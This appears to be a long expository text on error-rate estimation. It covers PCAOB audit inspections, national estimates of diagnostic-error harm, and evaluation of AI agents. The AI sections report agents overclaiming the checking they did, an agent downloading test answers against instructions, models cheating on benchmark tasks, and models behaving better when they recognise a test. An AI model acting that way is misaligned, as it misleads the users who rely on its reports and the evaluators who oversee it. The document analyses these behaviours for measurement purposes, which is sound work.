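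The Big Four had 20 deficient audits out of 256 in 2025. Kramer's trend lines implied a rate of 14% to 17%, or about 36 to 44 audits. If they were right, the board would have had to remove the findings on some 16 to 24 audits from Part I.A. Inspectors and firms would have had comment forms for many of those audits.

The timing also partly weakens his argument. Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms* notes that the new board members took office in 2026, after the 2025 inspections. Bloomberg Tax's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (September 2025) reported that preliminary results already showed fewer deficiencies. But the new members were in office when the board approved the final reports, so they could have removed findings. Inspectors may also have become more cautious during 2025, when Congress was considering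 abolishing the PCAOB.

Other evidence that the regulator has weakened is mixed. The PCAOB completed 37 enforcement actions in 2025, 27% fewer than in 2024 and the fewest since 2021, according to Cornerstone Research's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. But audit inspections, which are separate from enforcement, barely fell, from just over 800 in 2024 (PCAOB, *Staff Update 2024 Inspection Activities Spotlight*, 2025) to 780.

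The most recent figures, which Jha reported in October 2026, cover firms of all sizes:

| Firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| US firms outside the global networks, inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
| US firms outside the global networks, inspected every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Non-US firms outside the networks | 76% | 58% |

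Smaller US firms improved about as much as the largest and most influential firms, or more, which makes it less likely that the PCAOB became more lenient with only the largest. Inspectors could still have become more lenient with everyone, but then the rate for non-US firms in the global networks should have fallen too, and it rose slightly. That favours better auditing in the United States as the explanation, though inspectors could also have become more lenient with US firms alone. Regulators elsewhere have also seen more problems at the same six networks, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*, which covers a survey of 52 jurisdictions.

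Published rates alone cannot settle the dispute. Suppose 25% of the inspected audits lack enough evidence and inspectors notice 80% of those, which gives a deficiency rate of 20%. The rate would fall to 8% if the share of inadequate audits dropped to 10%, or if that share stayed the same but inspectors noticed only 32% of the inadequate audits. Likewise, the rise after 2020 could reflect worse audits during the pandemic or stricter inspectors.

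To test for a change in strictness, the PCAOB could give its current inspectors a sample of files from 2023 without telling them the earlier results. If they found far fewer deficiencies than their predecessors had, inspectors would have become less strict. To learn whether the board had removed findings after the inspections, someone would instead have to compare the drafts and comment forms with the published reports. The law keeps these documents confidential, but Kramer notes that firms may show them to their clients' audit committees, the directors who oversee the audit, and he thinks that Congress could demand them.

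Restatements over the next few years would be a more independent check, but a slow and weak one. With only one restatement from 312 inspections, even a doubling could easily be due to chance. Logothetis said in October that the PCAOB was still working to identify what had produced the results.

The series may soon be harder to continue. Logothetis wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audits and more on each firm's quality control system. The SEC approved changes to the underlying rule on 2 November, as Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. The new focus could reveal weaknesses that affect thousands of audits, but the public may learn less about them. By law, the PCAOB can publish its criticisms of a firm's quality control only if the firm fails to fix the problems within 12 months. On 1 September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) released such criticisms in two older reports.

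## National estimates of harm from diagnostic error

Hospitals do not register missed diagnoses, because they rarely know about them, so researchers who want a national total have to build one by multiplication. For each disease they need three numbers:

serious harms = new cases a year × share that doctors miss × share of the missed patients who die or become permanently disabled

Some researchers estimate national harm by adding up the harm from diagnostic errors in the diseases they have data on, then scaling up the total to cover other diseases. This method produced the best-known US estimate, 795,000 deaths and permanent disabilities a year.

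### Building a total from 15 diseases

Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023), in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, focused on cancers, infections and vascular events such as strokes and blood clots. Earlier clinical studies had attributed about three quarters of the serious harm from misdiagnosis to these three groups.

To count new vascular events and infections, the team used 21.5 million records of US hospital stays from 2012 to 2014, weighted to represent 35.8 million stays a year. It took new cancers from registries. The team then chose five diseases from each group and looked up how often doctors miss them, using 47 studies of about 943,000 patients. Five of the 15 diseases show how the results vary:

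| Disease | New cases a year | Share missed | Deaths and permanent disabilities | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 952,000 | 17.5% | 94,000 | 51,000–148,000 |
| Sepsis | 1,345,000 | 9.9% | 79,000 | 23,000–165,000 |
| Pneumonia | 1,469,000 | 9.5% | 68,000 | 16,000–103,000 |
| Heart attack | 1,242,000 | 1.5% | 10,000 | 7,000–15,000 |
| Spinal abscess | 14,000 | 62.1% | 5,000 | 4,000–6,000 |

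For stroke, a 17.5% miss rate among 952,000 patients gives about 166,000 missed diagnoses. The team estimated that 56% of those patients, or 94,000, died or became permanently disabled. Heart attacks are more common than strokes but account for about a ninth as many of these deaths and disabilities, because doctors rarely miss them.

Serious harms from the 15 diseases add up to 403,000. The team assumed that doctors miss other vascular events, infections and cancers as often as the five named diseases in the same group, which raised the sum to 603,000. Dividing by 0.758, the share of serious harm that the three groups cause, gives 795,000, or about 371,000 deaths and 424,000 disabilities. The plausible range is 598,000 to 1,023,000. The 15 diseases account for 50.7% of the total, so about half of it comes from diseases for which the team had no miss rates.

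The share of patients with a missed diagnosis who are seriously harmed is the weakest of the three numbers, because few studies measure it for a single disease. The team pooled five studies with 1,216 diagnostic errors, of which 374 (31%) led to serious harm. It then adjusted the rate for each disease by how often malpractice claims about that disease involved a serious injury. According to the supplement to the team's 2023 paper, these adjustments affect the ranking of the diseases but not the total. The 795,000 harms are 31% of the estimated 2.59 million missed diagnoses, so the national figure depends heavily on those 374 patients.

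The definition of harm is also broad, covering patients who suffered serious harm from a disease their doctors missed, whether or not a prompt diagnosis would have prevented that harm. If 30% of the missed stroke patients would have died or become disabled anyway, misdiagnosis would account for about 44,000 of the 94,000 harms. Newman-Toker and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much of the harm was preventable.

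Finally, 24 clinical experts judged whether the estimates looked believable. Their review could catch an absurd number, but specialists seldom hear about the patients they missed, so they are not in a good position to check a miss rate.

### What moves the total most

The largest single change in the total comes from how the team counted cases. It included a disease listed as either the first or second diagnosis on the hospital's record. Counting only the first lowers the total by about 30%, to 549,000. That is below the published range, which allows for uncertainty in the rates but not for this choice. The second diagnosis can be a real additional case, such as a stroke in a patient admitted with an infected heart valve, but a patient whose pneumonia led to sepsis could be counted twice.

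The total depends most on the rates for stroke, sepsis, pneumonia and the unnamed infections. The miss rate for sepsis could be anywhere from 2.8% to 20.6%. If the harm from all four were at its lowest plausible value, the total would be a little over 500,000.

The team calculated the range by drawing each input at random, independently of the others, ten million times. In such a simulation, a rate that is too high for one disease tends to offset one that is too low for another. If most of the original studies counted delays as missed diagnoses too readily, their errors would not cancel out, and the true range would be wider.

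The total also leaves out diagnoses of diseases patients do not have, such as the pneumonia the GP treated in the woman with the cough, and any harm from treating them.

### The dispute over emergency departments

*Diagnostic errors in the emergency department* (Newman-Toker, Peterson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 279 studies for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). It estimated that doctors make a diagnostic error in 5.7% of emergency visits and that these errors lead to death or permanent disability in 0.3% of visits. Across 130 million US visits a year, this would mean 7.4 million errors and about 370,000 serious harms, including 250,000 deaths. AHRQ added errata and an addendum in August 2023.

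Nine emergency medicine organisations objected in *Multi-Organizational Letter Regarding AHRQ Report on Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (2022) that the report's 5.7% error rate combined only two studies, neither of them American. At a hospital in the Canary Islands, reviewers found errors in about 4.1% of patients whom emergency doctors had sent home. At a Swiss hospital, 12.3% of admitted patients later received a meaningfully different diagnosis. Spain had no specialist training in emergency medicine until 2011, and Switzerland still had none.

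The organisations also argued that a changed diagnosis is often not an error. An emergency doctor who rules out the life-threatening causes of chest pain and admits the patient has done the job, even if ward doctors find the cause three days later. The Swiss researchers themselves had said they were studying discrepancies. The review used the same broad definition of error as SPADE's designers, which includes unavoidable errors, so the two sides disagreed partly about what to count.

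The death rate is much less certain. It comes from a 2004 Canadian study that followed 503 patients, one of whom died after a diagnostic error. Doctors had referred this patient to cardiology for chest pain, but the cause was a tear in the aorta. One death in 503 is 0.2%, or about 260,000 deaths in 130 million visits. *An incorrect report on emergency department diagnostic errors* (2023), in the American College of Emergency Physicians' magazine ACEP Now, puts the true 95% confidence interval at 6,500 to 1.4 million deaths. It calls the review's "plausible range" of 0.1% to 0.4% arbitrary.

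The Canadian patients were also atypical, because they came from the part of the department that treats the more serious cases. This probably made the death rate higher than for all visits. On the other hand, the study excluded people too ill to consent.

In their reply, Newman-Toker and Robinson (2022) accepted that the existing research was imperfect and that others should confirm the results. They also called an error rate of only 5.7% a testament to emergency physicians' skill. According to Relias Media's *ED Physicians Dispute Claims of High Diagnostic Error Rates*, the review team said that two independent studies supported a death rate of 0.2% to 0.3%. The team added that 0.2% of visits corresponded to 6.7% of the deaths associated with emergency departments, in line with autopsy research.

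This second argument appears to imply too many deaths. If 0.2% of visits make up 6.7% of the deaths, then about 3% of all visits are followed by a death. In 130 million visits that would be 3.9 million deaths a year, but only about 3.3 million Americans died of any cause in 2022. Some people visit several times before they die, so one death could be counted more than once. More likely, the comparison describes patients who are sicker than the average visitor, in which case the 0.2% should not be applied to all 130 million visits.

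The critics' preferred studies put the death rate between zero and 0.0074%, or at most about 9,600 deaths a year. These figures are probably too low, because studies that rely on records miss patients who die at home or return to a different hospital. The available evidence is not good enough to estimate the number of deaths to within a factor of ten. Both sides also have an interest in the answer. The organisations represent emergency physicians, and Newman-Toker is a former president of the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, which helped to fund the national estimate.

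### Why agreement between the estimates reassures less than it seems

Newman-Toker's team checked the 795,000 by building a second total from the places where patients receive care. It came to about 855,000, with a range of 490,000 to 1,659,000:

| Where the error occurs | Serious harms a year | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital wards | 135,000 | Review of 22 studies, combined with a Dutch study of how serious the harm was |
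| Emergency departments | 430,000 | The disputed emergency review |
| Primary care | 206,000 | About a seventh of the emergency rate |
| Specialist clinics | 85,000 | About half the primary care rate |

The last three rows depend on the emergency rate and make up 84% of the second total. If that rate were half as high, the total would be about 495,000. The check is therefore no more reliable than the emergency review, which based its death rate on a single death. The review also supplied the miss rates for five of the 15 diseases in the first total, including stroke and sepsis, although those rates come from many more patients.

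The team also made three estimates of deaths from diagnostic error in hospitals: 72,000, 82,000 and 105,000. The lowest and the highest both use the Dutch study to work out how many harms were deaths, so an error in that study's figure would push both estimates in the same direction. The middle one is more independent because it comes from autopsies, but it counts every major error as fatal. About half of those were class II errors, which by Goldman's definition are errors whose correction would not have changed the outcome. Leaving them out would lower the estimate to about 41,000.

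### Counting errors instead of harm

Singh, Meyer and Thomas (2014) used three large observational studies to estimate how often doctors misdiagnose outpatients. *Factors and impact of physicians’ diagnostic errors in malpractice claims in Japan* gives their estimate as 5.08%, or about 12 million American adults a year. That is more than four times the 2.59 million missed diagnoses behind the 795,000 figure, but the 2.59 million include only dangerous diseases.

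Other estimates are much higher. Newman-Toker (2025), in *Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really*, applies an average error rate of 6.2% to visits of every kind, which gives about 75 million errors a year. If the rate is 10 to 15%, as some experts have guessed, the total would be 120 to 180 million.

Much of the difference comes from how studies define an error. Some cancer studies count a delay of less than a month. By that definition, more than half of patients may have had an error, but fewer than 1% of the errors do serious harm. In studies that count only delays of more than six months, fewer than 10% of patients have had an error, but a quarter to a half of the errors do serious harm. Errors in diagnosing harmless conditions are also easy to miss. In one trial, doctors misdiagnosed a common, self-limiting kind of vertigo in more than 90% of cases, and Newman-Toker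 estimates that these misdiagnoses alone could add five million errors a year.

Deaths and permanent disabilities are easier to define, so estimates of harm should vary less. But researchers still have to decide whether the error caused the death.

### The older dispute over deaths from medical error

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors of every kind caused 44,000 to 98,000 deaths a year in US hospitals. The estimate led to hearings in Congress, according to *Global Trends and Forecast of the Burden of Adverse Effects*. The upper end can be roughly reproduced from the Harvard study, in which 3.7% of patients had an adverse event, 13.6% of those events led to death, and reviewers saw an error in 58% of all the events. Multiplying these rates by 34 million admissions gives about 99,000 deaths. The calculation assumes that errors were as common in the fatal cases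 as in the others, and that the patients would have lived without the error.

Makary and Daniel estimated in 2016 that medical error killed about 250,000 people a year in the United States, and claimed that this made it the third leading cause of death. Shojania and Dixon-Woods disputed this in *Estimating deaths due to medical error* (2017). The estimate would be about a quarter of the 980,000 deaths in US hospitals in 2014, but reviewers of hospital deaths in England and at US Veterans Affairs hospitals had judged only 5 to 6% preventable.

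Newman-Toker and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Rodwin and others (2020) for the range of published estimates of preventable deaths, 12,500 to 250,000 a year. They suggest that their own estimate of 371,000 deaths from diagnostic error may exceed the deaths from all other safety problems combined. This is possible, since the older studies covered only hospitals and often overlooked missed diagnoses. But reviewers in those studies had to judge whether better care would have saved the patient, and the 371,000 includes deaths that nobody has judged in that way, so the two kinds of total should not be ranked against each other.

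An older estimate for diagnostic errors alone is 40,000 to 80,000 hospital deaths a year. It came from multiplying hospital deaths by the error rate found in autopsies, and Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023) call it "back-of-the-napkin."

### Newer estimates for hospital patients

Newman-Toker's 2025 editorial discusses a study in which Dalal and colleagues reviewed 675 of 9,147 general medicine admissions at a large academic hospital in Boston. They oversampled cases likely to contain an error, then weighted the results to represent all the patients. Two reviewers read each case and a panel of five other clinicians settled the borderline ones. The researchers estimated that diagnostic errors had severely harmed 1.1% of patients (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.68%).

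Applied to all 34 million US admissions, that rate would mean about 376,000 patients a year, 2.8 times the earlier figure of 135,000. Allowing for chance alone, the range is 187,000 to 571,000. Newman-Toker thinks the researchers found more harm because they used more sources of data and 90 days of follow-up. He acknowledges that patients admitted for planned surgery probably face a lower risk than general medicine patients. On the other hand, academic hospitals may do better than average.

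Newman-Toker updates the national total to 909,000 (range 684,000 to 1,170,000), but the increase comes from newer visit counts, not new evidence about errors. The figure of 376,000 would be 41% of this total. He finds that share believable because its uncertainty range overlaps with the 28 to 34% of serious harms that occur in hospital patients according to malpractice claims. Two years earlier, his team had treated 28% as a kind of upper limit and used it to support an estimate of 17%. Because the malpractice data have been used to support both 17% and 41%, they provide little evidence for either.

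He also argues that diagnostic errors very likely contribute to between 5% and 20% of all US deaths, and that the national total fits this range. But he takes the range from the 2023 paper itself, so it is not an independent check.

*Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* reports errors in 52 of 347 patients (15%), with major harm in five (1.4%). The rate of major harm is close to the Boston rate, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 3.3%. Applied to the whole country, that range would be 160,000 to 1.1 million people.

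Newman-Toker prefers to measure preventability by changing care and seeing whether harm falls. If a change reduces deaths from misdiagnosis, those deaths were preventable, and no reviewer has to imagine what would have happened otherwise. He points to heart attacks, of which doctors now miss only 1 to 2% after hospitals adopted better tests and standard procedures for chest pain, with financial incentives to use them.

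## Testing AI agents on tasks with known answers

Suppose a manager asks an AI agent to read 60 supplier invoices and report what her company spent last year. An hour later she has four pages with headings, charts and a total of $412,600. The total and one of the charts are wrong because the agent added one large Canadian-dollar invoice as if it were in US dollars. She delegated the work to avoid opening the invoices, so she has no reason to look at them now, and she is satisfied with the report.

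An agent may also report more checking than it did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which agents reviewed large collections of files and wrote a one-page brief. The files contained planted problems, such as software that stored full payment-card numbers. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Fable, left 128 reviews incomplete. In 87 of the briefs from those reviews (68%), the agent explicitly overstated what it had checked.

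To measure such errors, researchers can give agents tasks whose answers they already know, as black-box studies do with forensic examiners.

### Many runs, few cases

Researchers can give an AI agent the same case a thousand times, and it will not tire or remember earlier attempts. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports on 12 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. The researchers scheduled each combination to attempt the same 739 tasks four times, for a total of 35,472 attempts. They could change one component while keeping everything else the same, which nobody can do with a doctor.

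Repeated runs on the same case add less information than they seem to, because they often give the same result. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, planted defects in eight pieces of code and ran several AI reviewing methods three times on each. One method that read the code twice found the defect in 22 of 24 runs, compared with 14 of 24 for a single reading. If the 24 runs were independent, the difference would be statistically significant (p = 0.017). When Kwon treated the eight cases as the units instead, p rose to 0.0625. In about two thirds of the combinations of case and method, the three runs either all found the defect or all missed it.

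A standard formula gives the number of independent cases that a set of runs is worth:

effective cases = total runs / (1 + (runs per case − 1) × correlation between runs of the same case)

With eight cases, a thousand runs of each and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same case, the 8,000 runs give about as much information as 16 independent cases. Running each case a million times would add almost nothing. The firearms studies had the same problem, with thousands of comparisons from a few dozen guns. Kwon estimates that the experiment needed 12 to 25 cases rather than more repetitions. Kwon's preprint is small and has a single author, but the arithmetic applies to any test of agents.

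A single run per case is not enough either. In the first round, two of Kwon's methods used identical instructions, yet one found 15 of 24 defects and the other found 20.

Agents also change much faster than doctors do. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) tested how well agents prepare neuroscience data for reuse. Scores rose significantly when the researchers replaced Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and again when they rewrote the instructions. In a different harness, the GPT model did worse and Opus did about the same. An error rate therefore applies only to one combination of model, instructions and harness, and a company can change any of these overnight. Researchers can easily repeat the test on the new version, but if they rewrote the instructions after seeing an agent's mistakes, they need fresh tasks, because the improvement may apply only to the old ones.

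### Editing a document and undoing the edit

Writing an answer key for every task takes a lot of work. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) avoids this by giving models edits that can be reversed. In one example, a model splits a charity's accounts into files by type of expense. In a new session, the model gets those files and an instruction to merge them in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original accounts, so they serve as the answer key.

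The test, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of professional document, from recipes to crystallography files. Software written for each kind compares the final document with the original. With a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score sharply, while writing 0.2 kilograms instead of 200 grams does not. The researchers chained ten round trips, or 20 edits, and calculated

score after k edits = similarity between the original and the document after k/2 round trips

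Six of the 19 models show the range of results:

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs that lost ten points or more in a single round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

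The top three models lost an average of 25% of the content, and the best lost 19%. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20, so a short test would not have revealed the difference.

Most of the damage came from a few large failures, although the averages suggest a gradual decline. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, these failures accounted for 86% of the total loss and occurred in 38% of runs, so an affected run lost about 43 points to them on average. A client would usually get back a nearly intact document and sometimes a badly damaged one, with no sign of which she had.

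Scores also depended on the length and type of document. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and 59.9 on documents of 10,000. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models finished with at least 98. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* gives the average loss for Python as under 1%, compared with 19 to 34% for strong models across all documents.

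A round trip can miss errors in the version the client would have received. Suppose a model converts a ledger from dollars to euros at the wrong rate, then converts it back at the same wrong rate. The dollar figures come out right, although every euro figure was wrong. Laban and colleagues think errors are very unlikely to cancel out this way, which is reasonable for random slips but less so for a mistake the model makes every time. A half-finished edit is also easier to undo than a complete one. The researchers had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 edits, and it rated about 17% as only partly carried out, so the models' scores may be slightly too high.

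In the main experiment, models had to write out the whole document again for every edit. When the researchers gave four models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, scores fell by a further six points on average. The sharpest criticism came from a commenter on the discussion site Hacker News, who objected that reading a whole file and writing it back is the same process with an extra step. Tools that replace only the relevant passage would leave the rest of the document untouched. The objection is largely fair, since GPT-5.4 wrote out files itself in about half of its tasks even though it could have used code.

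Microsoft, which employs the researchers, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and says commercial systems can reduce the damage with automatic checks and specialised tools. Microsoft sells such systems, but the researchers had already warned in the paper that their tools were basic. Running the same tasks in several harnesses, as *DocOps* (2026) does with different document tasks, would show how much of the damage is due to the tools.

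The figures are also going out of date. Scores for OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 to 71.5 between the versions of November 2024 and March 2026, and newer models such as GPT-5.6 have come out since.

### Planting errors to test the checker

Nobody can undo a summary or a recommendation, so the round trip would not help with the report on the invoices. The manager could ask someone to check the report, but she would need to know how good the checker is. Researchers can measure this by planting errors in finished work and counting how many the checker catches.

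Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, did this in two experiments with reports by AI agents that carry out scientific research. In the first, they took 50 claims from an agent's report on classifying stars and corrupted 25 of them, for example by inflating a result or deleting a caveat. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. A second AI system then labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. The researchers scored it with a measure called F1:

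F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

Precision is the share of flagged claims that were really corrupted. The checker scored 0.965 when it had the first agent's complete research records and 0.268 when it had only the report. The second score is lower than the 0.667 it would have received for flagging all 50 claims. One likely reason is that the checker called many claims uncertain, which did not count as catching them.

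The score of 0.965 would mean much less in a report with few errors. If the checker caught 96.5% of the corrupted claims and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the sound ones, it would score 0.965 when half the claims were corrupted. But in a report with one wrong claim in 50, it would raise nearly two false alarms for every error it caught.

In the second experiment, eight people each had an hour to review a research paper with 36 planted errors. Four had the paper and the agent's code. The other four also had the research records and an AI assistant that could search them.

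| | Paper and code only | With records and AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Average planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Share of planted errors found | 0.7% | 9.7% |

Queen and colleagues describe this as a 14-fold improvement, but the first group found only one planted error. If it had found two, the improvement would have been sevenfold. The first group was also forbidden to use any AI, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the records from that of the assistant. The clearest result is that even the better-equipped reviewers missed about 90% of the planted errors. The researchers had already removed the easiest errors and those almost impossible to find in an hour.

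Planted errors can also help estimate how many genuine ones remain, in the same way as marked fish in a lake:

estimated genuine errors = genuine errors found × errors planted / planted errors found

If reviewers find 9 of 36 planted errors and 5 genuine ones, the formula gives an estimate of 20 genuine errors in total. To use the formula, someone has to confirm which of the reviewers' other findings are real errors. In the second group, 19 of the 33 findings matched no planted error, and each could have been a real error or a false alarm.

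The formula also assumes that genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones. The planted errors in these experiments made a report disagree with the agent's own records, so a checker could find them by comparing the two. In a different project, the same system sorted genes into families by the first letters of their names, which made no biological sense. Comparing the report with the records could miss such a mistake, because both could contain it. A checker's score on planted errors may therefore not apply to other kinds of error.

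### When the answer key is wrong

An answer key can contain errors. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark in which models fix faults in real software and automated tests check whether each fix works. The auditors found that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems they examined had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 audited problems, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark and which the auditors chose because models often failed them. Across the whole benchmark, at least 82 of about 500 problems were faulty, or 16%. If the tests for those problems rejected every correct solution, a model that made no mistakes would have a measured error rate of 16%.

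The audit examined problems that models had failed, so few of the 138 would have had tests that were too lenient. Such tests accept wrong solutions, and models seldom fail them. The audit is therefore good evidence that the benchmark exaggerated some errors, but poor evidence of how many errors the benchmark missed.

Rigid scoring, like a faulty test, can mark correct actions as wrong. *DelegationBench* (2026) tested whether agents took the action a user intended. People who judged the actions without knowing which model had taken them marked more of them correct than software that required an exact match with the expected command.

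LLM judges can be too lenient. Laban's team asked GPT-5.4 to rate how closely edited documents matched the originals, then compared its ratings with those of the specialised software. On documents similar in length to the original, where the comparison is hardest, the correlation was 0.47, so GPT-5.4's ratings accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in damage. LLM judges tended to give high marks to documents that looked right but contained serious errors, like the report on the invoices.

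### Leaked answers and cheating

A test also fails if the agent can get hold of the answers. OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench problems in training. In a test of predictions about proteins, Queen's team had to exclude Kosmos, a rival research agent, because it had retrieved the answers from the internet. Their own agent had also downloaded test data, despite instructions not to. After an audit of its records revealed this, they restored an earlier version of the work, blocked the relevant websites and reran the later stages.

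If the researchers had not noticed, both agents might have seemed to make fewer errors than they did. Keeping the answers secret is therefore as important as making them correct, but it is hard when the agent needs the internet to do the task.

Researchers who notice cheating still have to decide how to score it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In June 2026 its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating.

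An invented set of 100 attempts at tasks of one length shows how this can happen. The model succeeds honestly in 40, fails in 30 and cheats in 30:

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 40 / 100 = 40% |
| Left out | 40 / 70 = 57% |
| Counted as success | 70 / 100 = 70% |

Under the first rule, the model completes fewer than half of the tasks of this length. Under the other two, it completes at least half, so the estimate also depends on longer tasks, where the same choice of rule comes up again.

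Researchers in the firearms studies had a similar choice to make about inconclusive answers, and leaving them out looked like a fair compromise there too. For a client, counting cheating as failure makes the most sense, because an agent that tricks the scoring software has not done the work. The other rules are meant to estimate what the model could do if it tried. Leaving the cheating out works for that purpose only if the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the ones it attempted honestly.

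### Agents that recognise a test

Doctors treat actors posing as patients better when they know about the test in advance, and AI agents may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and that this can make them behave better. Even if researchers don't tell an agent about a test, it may recognise one from unusually tidy files or an improbable request.

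The measured error rate is then a mixture:

measured rate = share of tests recognised × error rate when recognised + share not recognised × error rate when not recognised

If an agent recognises 40% of tests and makes errors in 2% of those and 10% of the rest, its measured error rate is 6.8%. Its error rate on real work is 10%, assuming that it never mistakes real work for a test and that the tasks are equally hard.

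Researchers could try to separate recognised tests from unrecognised ones by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. But a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, so some recognised tests would be counted as unrecognised. In the example, if the search missed a quarter of the recognised tests, the apparent rate for unrecognised tests would fall from 10% to about 8.9%. Recognised tests may also differ from unrecognised ones in other ways, as they may have in the Houston crime laboratory.

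If an agent can tell that it is being tested, the effect on its measured error rate depends on the type of error. An agent that overlooks a currency symbol because it reads scanned invoices badly will probably overlook it in a test as well. Recognizing the test matters more for errors that extra effort or honesty would prevent, such as claiming to have read files that the agent never opened.

### Users who leave things out

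Most tests state the task completely, but real clients often don't. *DelegationBench* used 48 pairs of scenarios in which an agent had to decide whether to act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. The scenarios in each pair differed in one feature, such as whether the agent could reverse the action. Weiner's team tested doctors in a similar way, changing only what an actor playing a patient revealed when asked.

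The researchers tested ten models in 7,800 evaluations. When the instructions stated the rules, the models' balanced accuracy (accuracy calculated separately for each correct response, then averaged) was between 97.3% and 100%. The errors appeared when the instructions were ambiguous. A test with complete instructions would therefore mainly show that the models can follow rules, much as a vignette mainly shows what a doctor knows.

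When a model asked only for permission, a plain "yes" solved the problem 97.5% of the time. A "yes" was much less reliable when the model also asked for information, because it does not supply a missing date or address.

Simulated patients can test a medical chatbot in the same way. A language model could play the patient in Weiner's asthma script, and researchers could run all four versions hundreds of times. In the version where the patient can't afford his inhaler, the chatbot would pass only if it asked about money and then suggested a cheaper inhaler.

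Error rates measured with simulated patients will probably be too low, because a language model playing a patient is likely to describe its symptoms clearly and answer the question the chatbot asked. Real people may misread the question, leave out a symptom or stop typing before the chatbot reaches the important point. Researchers could check by giving the same script to human volunteers and comparing how often the chatbot discovers the problem with the inhaler.

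## Estimating AI agents' errors on real work

Real work has no answer key, so companies that use AI agents often have an LLM judge grade the results. The measured error rate depends heavily on what they tell the judge to count as an error, as a recent audit of AI note-taking shows.

Some doctors use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note, which the doctor then checks and signs. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran three commercial products on the same 142 consultations, none with a real patient, and collected 565 notes. The researchers work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems. They used none of its commercial products in the audit, but reports of frequent errors could help its business.

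The AI model Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of fault and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each checked these against the transcript, and were told to reject a claimed error whenever they could defend doing so. A third model settled disagreements. The models upheld 618 errors in 177 notes (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0 to 35.6%).

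Some of the errors could be dangerous. One product halved a dose of paracetamol. Two invented physical examinations for telephone consultations. When a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies, one product recorded an allergy to aspirin, which could lead staff to withhold the drug during a heart attack. The products also invented names and dates that a patient's record would normally supply. Without those two kinds of error, the rate was 24.8%.

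The researchers then repeated the last step on 115 of the notes, which contained 1,295 possible errors. They told Opus 5 to uphold anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if it was minor, and changed nothing else:

| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, told to reject doubtful claims | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, same instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
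| Both, with a third model to settle disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Opus 5, told to uphold anything worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Fox and colleagues do not claim that any of these is the true rate. Fox, who is a physician, and a clinician from outside the study each judged a sample of claims without knowing what the models had decided. They confirmed 32 of 33 errors that the models had upheld, which suggests few false alarms. But they also accepted all 13 rejected claims in their samples, so by their standard the first instruction was too strict. Because they accepted 45 of 46 claims overall, they may have tended to agree with whatever someone had flagged. Including some claims known to be false would have tested this.

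The models also confirmed some kinds of error much more often than others. They upheld 32.2% of the claims about wrong doses and measurements but only 6.1% of those about missing facts. A judge needs a view of what the note should contain to spot a missing fact. In a companion test, LLM judges distinguished notes with added or altered content from sound ones fairly well, scoring 0.79 to 0.94 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. They scored only 0.50 to 0.63 on notes with missing content. A judge would therefore be particularly bad at catching an agent that left something out.

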